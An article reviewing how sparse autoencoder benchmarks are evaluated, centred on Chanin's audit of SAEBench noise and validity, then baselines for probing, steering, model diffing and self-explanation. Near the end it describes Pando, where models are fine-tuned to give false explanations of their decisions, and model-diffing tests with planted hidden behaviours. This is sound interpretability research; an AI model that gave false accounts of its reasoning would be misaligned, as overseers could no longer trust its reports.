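Tuning on a score can produce better SAEs only if the score separates good SAEs from bad ones. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (May 2026), David Chanin tested whether six SAEBench evaluations do this. He evaluated the same SAE repeatedly, tracked scores during training, and compared scores with the known ground truth on synthetic data. He concluded that researchers should stop using SCR and TPP, and that the other scores are noisier than the field assumes.

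Chanin, who raises this criticism, is a member of the SAEBench team led by Karvonen and colleagues. The audit covers SCR, TPP, sparse probing, a newer 113-task version of sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL. It leaves out the absorption metric, which diagnoses a single fault, and unlearning, which needs chat models.

### Evaluating one SAE five times

SAEBench normally gives an SAE the same score on every run. Chanin ran each evaluation five times, with different random seeds, on one SAE with about 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma models. Because the SAE stayed the same, any variation in its scores was noise from reseeding.

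| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 tasks, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, combined | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Original sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Original sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
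| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

The last column applies when a developer evaluates two SAEs once each. It equals 3.93*s*, where *s* is the standard deviation in the table. The difference between two scores has twice the variance of one score, so its standard deviation is √2 × *s*. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of *s*, Chanin multiplies this by 2.78, the cut-off from the *t* distribution, instead of the usual 1.96.

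Suppose two SAEs score 0.174 and 0.194 on SCR with ten latents removed. The second score is more than a tenth higher, but chance could easily explain the gap of 0.020 because it is below 0.031, which is 3.93 times the standard deviation of 0.008. The problem is worse for TPP with ten latents removed, where the average score was 0.025 and the standard deviation was 0.010. Two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.04 to pass the same threshold, which is more than the average score.

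Averaging several evaluations of each SAE lowers the threshold. For *S* evaluations per SAE, the audit gives the formula

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{S}}$$

where $t_{2S-2}$ is the cut-off for 2*S* − 2 degrees of freedom. The audit then states that this comes to roughly 1.6*s* for three evaluations and 1.0*s* for five. The formula actually gives 2.27*s* and 1.46*s*, and the printed figures are what remains if one forgets the √2.

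| Evaluations per SAE | Correct multiple of *s* | Printed multiple | Threshold for SCR, 10 removed | Threshold for SCR, 500 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 0.031 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 2.27 | 1.6 | 0.018 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 1.46 | 1.0 | 0.012 | 0.032 |
| 10 | 0.94 | none | 0.008 | 0.021 |

A developer who averaged three evaluations and found a gap of 0.015 on SCR would count it as reliable using the printed multiple, even though the gap is below the correct threshold.

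These thresholds are rules of thumb. With five runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. Chanin repeated the test on three more SAEs, including one for GPT-2 and one for a Llama model, and found that the scores ranked in a similar order from noisiest to steadiest. The amount of noise varied, however, and SCR with 500 latents removed had a standard deviation of 0.060 on the GPT-2 SAE, nearly three times the figure in the table.

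RAVEL's combined score hardly varied between runs because the errors in its two parts cancelled. One part measures whether the intended fact changes, and the other measures whether other facts stay the same. They averaged 0.676 and 0.736, each with a standard deviation of almost 0.02, and the combined score of 0.706 is their midpoint. For it to vary so little, runs that did better on one part must have done worse on the other.

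Low reseed noise is also weak evidence that scores can be compared between papers. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues varied the setup of the automated interpretability procedure on two language models, with four ways of scoring descriptions. These choices changed the scores more than the design of the SAE did. A developer can therefore trust a gap of 0.02 between two SAEs scored the same way, but has less reason to trust the same gap between her result and one from another paper.

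### Scores that fall during training

An SAE normally improves as it trains, so a measure of its quality should rise. Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B for 1.5 billion tokens each, three times as long as the SAEs in the original suite, and scored them at 28 points during training. Two were Matryoshka SAEs and two were BatchTopK SAEs, which fix the average number of active latents. Each design had one version with 50 active latents and one with 100.

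Scores on the original sparse probing, the 113-task version, automated interpretability and the combined RAVEL metric rose for all four. TPP rose for all four with up to ten latents removed, and fell for all four with 50 or more removed. The audit's introduction says TPP gets worse the more an SAE trains, but this is true only with 50 or more latents removed.

SCR fell at every setting for both BatchTopK SAEs. With ten latents removed, the SAE with the faster decline lost 0.065 per billion tokens. That is a loss of about 0.09 over the 1.4 billion tokens Chanin used to fit the trend, three times the smallest reliable difference for single evaluations. SCR for the Matryoshka SAEs fell clearly only with 50 or more latents removed.

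A falling score could reflect a real change in the SAE. As training continues, the SAE might divide a general concept among more specific latents, so switching off ten of them would remove less of it. But sparse probing with a single latent improved over the same period, which would be surprising if concepts were being divided this way. Chanin goes further, arguing that the decline with 500 latents removed implies that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. The trends start after the first 100 million tokens, so they support only the weaker claim that further training lowers the score.

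### Telling similar designs apart

Developers compare variants of one design more often than designs as different as these. Chanin therefore trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in the number of partial reconstructions in each training step, from one to four. He trained each variant with three random seeds, then divided the variation in each score into differences between variants, differences between seeds of the same variant, and changes from one checkpoint to the next.

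| Score | Variant | Seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Probing on 113 tasks, 1 latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL, combined | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretability | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| SCR, 10 removed | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| TPP, 10 removed | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| Original sparse probing, 1 latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

In simulations with pure noise, differences between the variants accounted for more than 20 per cent of the variation in less than one in a thousand trials. They accounted for more than 20 per cent in only seven of the 34 actual scores. Three of the seven measure reconstruction in different ways, and a fourth is the fraction of latents that are ever active. The other three are the combined RAVEL score and the 113-task probing score with one latent and with five.

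Even seven may be too high, because the simulation treated all checkpoints as independent, whereas checkpoints from one run share the effect of its random seed. A standard check compares the variation between the variants' averages with the variation expected from seeds alone. For RAVEL, averaging over three seeds reduces the seed variation to about a third, or 26/3 = 8.7 per cent. The variation between variants is 25 per cent, or 2.9 times that, which is below the ratio of 4.1 that the usual 5 per cent test requires. The two probing scores pass easily, with ratios of about 10 and 8.

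On SCR and TPP with ten latents removed, each of the three seeds produced a different best variant. This is limited evidence against the metrics, because choosing among the four variants at random would give three different winners 37.5 per cent of the time. Chanin offers the result only as an illustration.

The average rank correlation between pairs of informative scores also fell, from 0.44 across the four very different SAEs to 0.08 across the four similar ones. Sparse probing with one latent ranked the similar SAEs in partly the opposite order to sparse probing with ten. With 20 or fewer latents removed, SCR separated the very different SAEs about as clearly as the original sparse probing did. Its weakness at those settings is the direction in which its scores change during training.

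### Building activations with known features

A score can be steady and still measure the wrong thing. To test for that, Chanin needed SAEs whose true quality he could compute, and used SynthSAEBench, the artificial benchmark he had built with Adrià Garriga-Alonso. As Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe it, the benchmark holds 16,384 features, each with its own direction in a space of 768 numbers. It generates an activation in four steps:

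1. Draw a random number for every feature, with slight correlations between them, and switch on each feature whose number exceeds a threshold. A feature that should be active 2 per cent of the time has a threshold of 2.05 on a standard bell curve.
2. Switch off every feature whose parent is off, and allow at most one child of each parent to stay on. "Golden retriever" needs "dog", and "dog" excludes "bird".
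3. Give each remaining feature a strength, typically around 4 or 5, and scale it with the strength of its parent.
4. Multiply each feature's direction by its strength, then add up the results and a fixed offset.

The activation is therefore

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b$$

where *d_i* is the direction of feature *i*, *c_i* is its strength (zero if it is off) and *b* is the offset. About 34 features are active at a time. Since 16,384 directions cannot all be perpendicular in 768 dimensions, they overlap slightly, and each feature's closest neighbour has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with it.

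SAEs train on these activations without seeing the directions, and two measures compare them with the truth. One is F1, the score that Claude raised in its overnight search, which concerns when latents are active. The other is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which concerns their directions. MCC pairs each latent with a different true feature so as to make the pairs as similar as possible, then averages the similarity:

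$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Here *w_j* is the latent's direction, and *K* is the number of pairs. A perfect dictionary scores 1.

### A perfect SAE with a mediocre SCR score

For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, using five designs at seven L0 values between 15 and 45. He then built artificial versions of three SAEBench tests. The SCR version, for example, used pairs of features from different families in place of gender and profession. RAVEL and automated interpretability need real text, so he could not include them.

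The table shows how each score's ranking of the 35 SAEs correlated with their ranking by MCC. The SAEs were narrower than the true dictionary, so the results concern the 4,096 most common features, which Chanin assumes the SAEs mainly learn.

| Score | Fewest latents | Middle setting | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing (1, 4, 16 latents) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500 removed) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
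| SCR (10, 100, 500 removed) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

SCR with ten latents removed ranked SAEs about as reliably as sparse probing with one latent. But Chanin also scored an SAE whose directions and activity were exactly right, and 11 of the 35 trained SAEs beat it on SCR at that setting. With 500 latents removed, better SAEs tended to score lower.

One possible reason is that a perfect SAE holds the unwanted cue in one or two latents. A test that removes ten also switches off eight or nine others, some of which may carry information the classifier needs. Removing 500 switches off an eighth of the dictionary. An SAE that spreads the cue over many latents would lose less of the useful information.

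The 35 SAEs differ in L0 as well as in design, and MCC tends to rise gently with L0. The correlation of −0.64 could therefore come from a score that falls as L0 rises, even if that score ranks designs correctly at the same L0, which is the comparison Karvonen and colleagues recommend. The main SAEBench results remove 20 latents, and the correlation was still positive at that setting.

Chanin also reports that the correlation for SCR with ten latents removed swings from 0.90 to −0.10 when the artificial data change slightly, for instance when features are active 50% more often. He thinks this swing is too large to be noise. But each correlation comes from only five trained SAEs, and the rank correlation between two unrelated orderings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5. The swing is a reason for caution about SCR, but it is much weaker evidence against it than the perfect SAE's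 low score.

The case against TPP is also mixed. No setting produced scores that both rose during training and correlated with the truth. Scores with 500 latents removed had a correlation of 0.60 with the truth but fell during training, while scores with ten removed rose during training but had no relation to the truth.

### Scrambling the decoder

Chanin also took a working SAE with about 16,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B and shuffled the decoder directions among the latents. A latent for French places would still activate on "Paris", but it might now add the direction for plural nouns.

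| Score | Intact SAE | Scrambled decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Original sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.857 |
| Probing on 113 tasks | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 |
| SCR, 10 removed | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 removed | 0.046 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined | 0.697 | 0.290 |

The first three scores did not change because they depend only on when latents are active. This is harmless for classifying text, but it is a serious gap for steering a model or removing a concept from it, because both depend on the decoder's directions.

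SCR and RAVEL clearly detected the scrambled decoder. TPP's drop is less certain than the audit suggests, because the intact SAE's TPP score had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs. Dropping SCR and TPP, as Chanin advises, would leave RAVEL as the only recommended concept test that depends on the decoder, and SAEBench's version works only with Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction scores would also detect a scrambled decoder, but they have other problems.

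### What tuning on these scores selects for

A developer who compares close variants using one run each will mostly select for a lucky seed. For SCR with ten latents removed, differences between the Matryoshka variants accounted for 9 per cent of the variation in scores. If the winning run scores 0.02 above average, its design accounts for at most about 0.09 × 0.02, or 0.002, of that lead. The seed may have produced a better SAE, but that advantage will not carry over when someone else trains the same design with a different seed. Trying more variants raises the winning score but not the proportion of the lead due to design.

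Choosing between checkpoints by their SCR scores introduces a bias. For one BatchTopK SAE, SCR fell by 0.065 per billion training tokens, so a developer who stopped training a billion tokens early would gain about twice the smallest reliable difference. The developer could report that gain honestly, with error bars, even though it came from selecting a less trained SAE.

The bias is largest with 500 latents removed. If scores and true quality were both normally distributed with a correlation of −0.64, the SAE with the highest SCR score out of 35 would on average have a true quality more than one standard deviation below the mean. Repeating the evaluation with new seeds would reduce random variation in the scores, but a poor SAE would then rank first more consistently.

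The audit weakens the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs but does not overturn it. SCR and TPP were two of the five SAEBench scores on which they did best, but their lead on the other three (absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing) remains. They also had the highest F1 and MCC of the five designs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared in SynthSAEBench.

That support also depends on details of the experiment. Korznikov and colleagues trained four designs on the same artificial data with their own settings, and Matryoshka SAEs came last. With 100 latents active, the average similarity between true features and their closest latents was 0.375 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.825 for TopK SAEs. Unlike Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, they included a TopK design, and they also used different L0 values and a measure that lets several features share one latent. Any of these differences might explain the reversal, so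 knowing the true features is not enough to settle which design is best.

SynthSAEBench can also become a target for optimization. After *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* appeared, the SAE researcher Bart Bussmann reported that his own Claude agents had reached an F1 of 0.989 on the benchmark, above the 0.974 of ordinary probes trained with the right answers. Their method checks whether removing each active latent would make the reconstruction worse. Because F1 compares latents directly with the truth, this is real progress on these data, but only on one of the two measures. An SAE's latents can be active at almost exactly the right times while their directions are still noticeably off.

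### Why 113 probing tasks work better

The probing score that did best in the audit comes from experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues, which the *SAE Probes Benchmark* package turned into a reusable test. The tasks are unusually varied. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* mentions classifying whether something appeared on the front page of a newspaper or later, and whether the second half of a text follows logically from the first. For each task, the test picks the latents whose average activity differs most between positive and negative examples, then trains a probe on those latents alone.

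Chanin credits the number of datasets in this version and the way it trains its probes. Training includes a penalty that keeps each probe's weights small. Cross-validation sets the strength of that penalty by testing several values on held-out parts of the training data, which lowers the risk that a badly chosen penalty distorts the result.

The audit's comparison of 113 datasets with five overstates the difference, because the original test draws 35 tasks from its five collections. If every task were equally noisy and independent, going from 35 to 113 would divide the noise by √(113/35), or about 1.8. With five latents, the standard deviation on the larger SAE fell from 0.003 to 0.002, roughly as expected. With one latent, it fell from 0.009 to 0.001, so something besides the number of tasks must also have reduced the noise.

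Averaging over more tasks also makes the score a better predictor of performance on new ones. If an SAE's advantage over a rival has a standard deviation of 6 percentage points across tasks, its average has a standard error of 0.6 points over 113 independent tasks and 2.7 points over five. The original 35 tasks may be closer to five independent tasks if results on tasks from the same collection are positively correlated.

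The improvement adds little running time. The *SAE Bench* documentation lists 25 minutes of preparation and five minutes per SAE for the new version, compared with 15 and three for the old. But the 113 tasks are public, so developers can still overfit to them. The Matryoshka variant that did best on this score with 16 latents was also different for each training seed.

### Good reconstruction from the wrong features

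Reconstruction was the steadiest metric in the audit. It had almost no seed noise and separated even close variants. But experiments with known features show that reconstruction can improve while the dictionary gets worse, so steadiness alone is not a good reason for developers to return to it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the clearest case in Matching Pursuit SAEs, which reconstructed activations best of the five designs but had poor MCC and F1. A Matching Pursuit SAE picks the latent that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder until it has used its quota of latents.

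To find out why, they squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, from 1,536 down to 256, so that the directions overlapped more. As the overlap grew, the other designs reconstructed less accurately, but Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed more accurately even though their MCC and F1 fell. When directions overlap, some latent usually points towards the remaining error by chance. Adding that latent reduces the error even if its feature is absent. A simple encoder has less opportunity to do this because it chooses all its latents at once.

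Other experiments also found that SAEs can reconstruct their inputs well without recovering the true features. In SynthSAEBench runs by Korznikov and colleagues, BatchTopK SAEs with 100 latents active explained 89 per cent of the variance, but their average similarity to the true features was only 0.49. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports 200 SAEs trained on data with 256 known features. Reconstruction error was close to its minimum, yet the SAEs matched only 215 features out of a possible 51,200 (256 for each SAE). The SAEs also kept 10 to 28 times too many latents active, so part of the failure may come from poor control of sparsity.

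Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, but researchers can check whether two SAEs trained with different seeds learn the same features. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) finds that when computing time is limited, reconstruction can seem to have settled while the similarity between the two dictionaries is still within 1.5 per cent of chance. Longer training made the dictionaries more similar, though agreement in how the latents behave lagged behind.

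Similarity between dictionaries needs to be compared with chance, because every direction in a large random dictionary resembles some direction in another. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu trained SAEs on a small model that performs an algorithmic task. Reconstruction stopped improving by the twentieth pass through the data, but the similarity between dictionaries kept rising for more than a thousand passes and reached 0.73, which is 2.44 times the random level of about 0.30. Restarting inactive latents raised the similarity to 0.888 after ten passes, but it then fell below that of ordinary training. A developer who stopped at ten passes and reported only the similarity would have claimed a consistency that did not last with further training.

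An SAE can still be useful as a whole when its latents agree poorly between seeds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that the latents that reappear in independently trained SAEs carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction. Poor agreement is a bigger problem for someone who studies one particular latent, which may never reappear. None of SAEBench's eight scores measures whether latents reappear across seeds.

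### Limits of the audit and the response so far

The tests during training used only Gemma-2-2B. The four very different SAEs had one training seed each, and the Matryoshka variants had three seeds each, which Chanin describes as the minimum for separating the sources of variation. The Matryoshka variants were trained on 300 million tokens, so they may not have finished improving.

The comparison with known truth assumes that every feature is a single direction and that activations are sums of these directions. Some concepts in language models may take other forms, and nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they overlap. The comparison is still a fair way to expose failures, because SAEs make the same assumption and should do well where it holds, but it is weaker evidence in favor of a score that passes. Rankings of SAE designs can also change within artificial data.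 When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary much more, the basic SAE with a plain sparsity penalty achieved the best MCC.

SAEBench's maintainers do not appear to have replied publicly to the audit. Version 0.6.0 of their package, which predates the audit, lists SCR, TPP and the 113-task probing score among its evaluations. Its documentation already warned that apparent improvements can be artefacts of sparsity or statistical noise, and advised developers to keep the batch size constant. Batch size matters for SCR in particular. On the artificial data, with degraded and perfect SAEs included, SCR's correlation with MCC was 0.79 when the biased probe was trained in batches of 16 examples and 0.54 when it was trained in batches of 64.

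## Missing baselines and selective reporting of tasks

Even a reliable score can mislead people about which tool to use if the comparison leaves out a strong alternative or the tasks on which the tool failed.

Suppose a team tests a new SAE-based classifier on six tasks and compares it with an ordinary probe, first with default settings and then with carefully tuned ones. The accuracies below are invented.

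| Task | New tool | Untuned probe | Tuned probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 96% | 90% | 95% |
| Sentiment | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| News topic | 90% | 82% | 86% |
| Grammar | 70% | 68% | 79% |
| Harmful requests | 82% | 84% | 93% |
| Sarcasm | 74% | 65% | 71% |
| **Average of all six** | 83.3% | 79.0% | 85.8% |
| **Average of language, news topic and sarcasm** | 86.7% | 79.0% | 84.0% |

Across all six tasks, the new tool beats the untuned probe by 4.3 points but loses to the tuned one by 2.5. If the team reports only language, news topic and sarcasm, the new tool beats the tuned probe too, by 2.7 points. The new tool beats the tuned probe on only four of the 20 possible sets of three tasks, but a reader who sees just one of those four sets cannot know this.

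### The benchmark lottery

In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in mainstream machine learning several years before the current interpretability suites appeared. They ranked over 55 models on every possible subset of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding. Across the 70 subsets of four tasks, six different models came first at least once, and there were almost 60 different top-three rankings.

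They found a similar pattern in Long Range Arena, a suite for models that process long inputs. The model with the best overall score did not come first on any task. They also list four rankings that each leave out one task, and two of these have a different winner. Some of these changes in rank may matter little in practice, because models with nearly equal scores can swap places after a tiny change.

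Dehghani and colleagues also describe researchers who run an experiment, get a poor result and leave it out, often to avoid negative reviews. Their examples come from recommender systems and Atari games, where researchers had more freedom to choose tests. Some Atari papers used 49 games and others used 57. A fixed suite makes omissions easier to notice because readers know the full list of tasks. The paper does not estimate how often researchers leave out poor results.

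In their early 2025 literature review, Kantamneni and colleagues named three interpretability studies in which SAEs had helped with a practical task. They knew of only two in which SAEs had not helped, which they called surprisingly few. Failures may have gone unreported, or few people may have been running such tests. The published papers are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and they are not evidence that anyone meant to mislead.

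SAEBench's unlearning score comes from a task on which SAEs failed. Smith and colleagues saw the task as a useful way to measure later SAE designs. But a developer who reports the best unlearning score of any SAE has not shown that anyone should use an SAE for unlearning.

### SAE probes against ordinary probes

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAEs help someone who already has good ordinary probes. They trained probes on Gemma-2-9B's activations for their 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. The baselines were five standard kinds of classifier, each with ten possible settings. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

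For each task they followed three steps:

1. Choose the baseline with the highest AUC on validation data, and record its AUC on separate test data.
2. Add SAE probes to the candidates, choose again by validation AUC, and record the new choice's test AUC.
3. Subtract the first test result from the second.

The difference can be negative, because an SAE probe might score best on validation data and then do worse on test data. With plenty of balanced training data, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly.

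SAEs seemed more likely to help when data were poor, since their latents might already represent the right concept. The team therefore cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, mislabelled up to half of the examples, or changed the kind of text between training and testing. On average, SAE probes gave no advantage under any of these conditions.

In one failure, a latent described as detecting "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 after translation into French. It was not active on the French phrase, so it had detected the English words rather than the general concept.

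Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset. Their probes used each latent's highest value in a text. The baseline used the highest value of each activation dimension, which summarises a text poorly because individual dimensions usually have no clear meaning.

Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced the apparent advantage and then removed much of it. SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of datasets. Taking each latent's highest value across the text raised this to 19.6 per cent. The team then added a stronger baseline, a probe that learns which tokens to read:

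$$\sum_t \mathrm{softmax}_t(x_t \cdot q)\,(x_t \cdot v)$$

Here *x_t* is the activation at token *t*. The learned weights *q* determine how much each token counts, and *v* determines what the probe detects there. With this baseline included, SAE probes won on only 8.7 per cent of datasets. The paper mentions 60 datasets, but the three percentages fit one, nine and four wins out of 46, so the exact rates are uncertain.

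SAEs also appeared to be good at finding errors in datasets. One latent was active on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known grammar dataset had labelled as correct. An ordinary probe flagged such errors too, but the latent classified the mislabelled sentences considerably more accurately.

The comparison was slightly uneven. The team used the layer on which the baselines did best and tried only one kind of classifier on SAE latents. But it also chose the SAE settings partly by their average test scores, which may have helped the SAEs. Ordinary probes also did better in Smith and colleagues' test on harmful requests.

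### Steering against prompting

Steering means changing a model's activations so that its answers express a chosen concept. The obvious alternative is to ask the model to include the concept. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues compared the two approaches on 500 concepts taken from published descriptions of SAE latents, at two layers in each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

Each method that needed training received 144 labelled examples per concept. To test steering, the team gave the model ten ordinary instructions and tried 14 steering strengths. It chose the best strength on five of the instructions and measured the result on the other five. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (*c*), following the instruction (*i*) and being fluent (*f*). The final score is the harmonic mean:

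$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer rated zero on any of the three gets a score of 0. A method therefore cannot do well by repeating "Golden Gate Bridge" and ignoring the question. The table gives average scores and the AUC for detecting concepts.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
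| ReFT-r1, the team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

The difference-in-means method subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It beat SAEs at both detection and steering. Choosing SAE latents with labelled examples greatly improved detection but not steering, so the latent that best detects a concept may not be good for producing it. The difference between detection and steering is even clearer for the ordinary probe.

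On the detection task, a baseline classifier that only counted words scored almost as well as the best-chosen SAE latents. Language models had written the test texts, and Wu and colleagues note that word counts can exploit statistical quirks in such texts. A high detection score is therefore weak evidence that a method has found anything more abstract than vocabulary.

They also acknowledge that poor descriptions of latents partly explain the SAEs' low scores. The automatic descriptions tend to focus on individual tokens and miss broader concepts. If a latent labelled "baseball" responds to scores of any kind, steering toward baseball with it will fail even if the latent has a clear effect.

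### Better labels for SAE latents

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested whether better labels would help. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, then looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They dropped rare tags, as well as latents that did poorly on a quick steering test, and kept the 50 best matches.

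On several forums, the chosen latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA did in AxBench, where LoRA scored about 0.6 on this model and SAEs scored between 0.14 and 0.19. Prompting was better overall, but the latents nearly matched it on the rating for including the concept, which suggests that the new labels described the latents' effects well. The researchers developed their method on one layer and seven forums, and kept another layer and four forums for a cleaner test.

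Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench and did not run LoRA on their own concepts, which weakens the comparison. Prompting scored higher on their concepts than on AxBench's, perhaps because the labels were simpler, so LoRA might have scored higher too.

Jørgensen and Hansen's selection of latents also changes what the experiment measures. AxBench starts with a sample of concepts and tests how well each method can steer towards them, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start with many possible pairs of latents and tags and keep the best matches. Their result shows that some latents steer well when people know what those latents represent. The SAE may still have no suitable latent for the particular concept a user wants.

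### Baselines that should fail

A baseline can be a strong rival, which tests whether a tool is worth using, or a deliberately useless version of the tool, which tests whether the score means anything. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. These models had learned nothing, so their SAEs could not reveal any learned computation.

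The team used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. It randomised all the parameters in one version and kept the trained embeddings in another. It also built a control that gave every occurrence of a token new random numbers, so that even a common word like "dog" had no consistent representation. A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE. To score each description, a language model judged whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the latent.

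In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and randomised versions was wider in the smallest model. The descriptions for random models may still have been accurate. If a random network represents each word consistently, an SAE can learn a latent for "dog", and that latent can be described accurately.

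Heap and colleagues found a clearer difference in how many tokens each latent responded to. They measured this with entropy:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where *p_t* is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token *t*, within the texts that activate it most. A latent active only on "dog" has an entropy of zero, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the latents became more abstract. In randomised models it stayed lower and did not rise in the same way. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction, however, since the control with meaningless embeddings had high entropy too.

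Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the SAE instead of the language model. These partly randomised SAEs nearly matched fully trained ones on classification and on editing facts. They scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85%.

These experiments show why an SAE's score should be compared with that of a random version. If the random version scores 0.87, a reported score of 0.90 is evidence for an improvement of 0.03. The interpretability comparison used only one run per SAE, so it does not measure how much scores vary between runs. The experiments do not show that ordinary SAE latents are meaningless.

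### Discovering differences between models

Probing and steering both start with a known concept, so they cannot test Peng and colleagues' argument that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown ones. Comparing two versions of a model is a better test, because the investigator does not know in advance what has changed.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected answers from pairs of models to 1,000 real user prompts. For the SAE method, they ran the answers through a separate language model and used an SAE on that model to find latents that were active more often for one model's answers than for the other's. For the simpler method, they prompted a language model to list the differences between each pair of answers, then grouped similar differences and summarised each group.

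Both methods produced hypotheses such as "model A uses more tables". A language-model judge checked these hypotheses on 500 new prompts. Frequency was the share of prompts on which a hypothesis applied to either model, and accuracy was the share of those prompts on which it picked the right model. One hypothesis about harmful advice was 100 per cent accurate but applied on 3.4 per cent of prompts, or about 17 of the 500.

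Across three pairs of models, the methods had similar accuracy and frequency, but the simpler one gave more general descriptions. When comparing two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the simpler method reported that the newer release used tables to organise information, while the SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that make up the tables. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7 to 13.9 per cent.

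In another pair, one model had been trained to give risky financial advice. Both methods detected the bad advice, but only the simpler method revealed that this model's average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. The SAE method found more specific patterns, such as a tendency to promote aggressive growth strategies.

Neither method found the planted behaviour in the third pair, where one model had learned to assume that the user was female. Neither could have found it, because both were given only the model's answers to the test prompts, and the model never stated the assumption there. The SAE ran on a separate model that processed the text, so this experiment provides little evidence about SAEs applied to the internals of the model being investigated. The evaluation also scored only the differences that the methods proposed, so it could not count real differences that both had missed.

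### When a model can explain itself

Asking the model may be the strongest simple baseline for hidden behaviour. If it answers truthfully, an investigator has little need for a white-box tool. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that controls how truthfully models explain themselves.

They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, watching a film or identifying a policy violation. Each input had ten fields, such as brand, colour and price, and each model learned a random decision tree that used between one and four of them. A model might approve a car only if it is new and costs less than $30,000, for instance. The models fell into three equal groups:

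- **No explanation:** the model learned only to give the decision.
- **Truthful explanation:** the model also learned to state the real reason, such as "because condition = New".
- **False explanation:** the model learned to cite a rule based on completely different fields, such as colour and seating.

An AI investigator saw ten inputs and the model's decision on each, usually along with the output of one tool. One language model used this information to guess the rule, and another applied the guess to 90 new inputs. Because everything else stayed the same, differences in accuracy show how useful each tool's output was to this investigator.

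| Information added to the ten examples | No explanation | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Prefilling with "yes, because" or "no, because" | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
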